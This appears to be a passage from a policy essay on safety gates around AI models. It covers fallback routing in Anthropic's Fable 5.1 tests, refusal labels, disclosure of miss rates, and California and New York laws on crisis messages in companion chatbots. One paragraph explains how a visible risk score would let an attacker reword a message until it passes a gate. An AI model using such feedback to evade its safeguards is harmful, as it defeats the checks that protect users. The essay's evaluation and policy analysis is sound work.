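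Fallback also distorts safety scores. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against attacks with its normal safeguards on. According to paddo's account of the system card, the safeguards sent 64% of the requests in one coding test to a fallback model, and all the successful attacks came from that model's responses, with none from Fable 5.1's own 2,826. The absence of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 is weak evidence about how it would handle the requests it did not receive, which were the ones the classifiers rated most dangerous.

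Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A gate can therefore make a system less safe even when it flags the right message, and outsiders could find the cause only by comparing the system with the ungated model.

All these scores are already out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 tops Snorkel AI's list for Agents' Last Exam with a pass rate of 38.2%.

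### What operators would have to disclose

The independent tests of Fable 5 were possible because Anthropic revealed when its gate had fired. In the API, a refusal includes a machine-readable category, such as "cyber" or "bio". If a fallback model answers, the response identifies that model. Testers can therefore sort thousands of results automatically, which they could not do reliably by searching the text for apologetic phrases.

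The labels are incomplete. The model's own refusals have the same stop code as the classifiers' blocks, and Anthropic tells developers to check the category to find out which classifier was responsible. But the category can be empty, which Anthropic describes as normal. The response doesn't include the risk score or the passage that triggered the block. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, testers had to find the switch in a separate log because the answer didn't mention it.

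Published routing rules would let outsiders check whether a gate follows its operator's policy. Without them, a tester who gets a templated reply can't tell whether it was a mistake or an intended restriction. According to DSIT, the GOV.UK Chat team tested its router on questions paired with the correct category and measured precision and recall. The team published neither the results nor the test questions, so the public can't tell how often the router misroutes a question.

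Miss rates are the hardest figures for outsiders to get, because they depend on real conversations. A researcher can send 500 risky messages and count how many get through, but those messages may be plainer or stranger than the ones users write. The operator would have to publish how it sampled real conversations, how many involved risk, what it counted as a failure and how many failures it found. The audit of Ash supplied most of this information.

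The objection that disclosure helps people get around the gate is strongest for risk scores. An attacker who saw a score fall from 0.90 to 0.85 would know that the new wording had helped, and could keep rewording the message until it passed. If the gate showed only a yes or no, the attacker would learn nothing from that change. Publishing the exact prompts and rules behind a gate carries a similar risk.

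The objection is much weaker for miss rates. An attacker who learns that a gate misses 5% of risky messages still doesn't know which 5%. Notices fall somewhere between the two, because an attacker can usually recognise a template or a refusal without being notified. It makes sense to give everyone notices, broad reasons and overall error rates, and to show scores and detailed rules only to vetted testers. The UK AI Security Institute had this kind of access when it tested OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.

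Outside testers may need to keep their tests secret too. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's retention rule would have covered its private questions. If a developer obtains a regulator's test messages, it can train the gate to recognise them, and the next test with the same messages will mostly measure that recognition. A regulator would need either an exemption from retention rules or a new set of messages for each test.

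### Laws on crisis messages

California has made one kind of gate a legal requirement. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are built to meet users' social needs. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also publish details of the protocol on their websites. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect messages expressing suicidal thoughts and to refer the user to a crisis service. A chatbot that only gives information, like the eating disorders charity's, may fall outside both laws.

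Neither law sets a maximum miss rate or requires an operator to show that its protocol catches most crises. California's comes closer by requiring operators, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and to describe their procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but an operator could use such a method and still set the threshold too high.

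The number of referrals is weak evidence of whether a protocol works, because a missed crisis produces no referral. If two operators each report 900 correct referrals, one with 1,000 users in crisis missed 10% of them, while one with 9,000 missed 90%. A third operator could report 900 referrals that are mostly false alarms. A chatbot with more users would also report more referrals even if its gate were no better.

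An outsider can check that a protocol exists by sending a plain statement of suicidal intent and looking for a helpline number. Nearly any keyword list would pass that test but could still miss less obvious messages, such as the "SH" in the Ash audit. California could make its reports informative by asking each operator to have clinicians read a random sample of conversations, and to report how many users in that sample needed a referral and how many received one.
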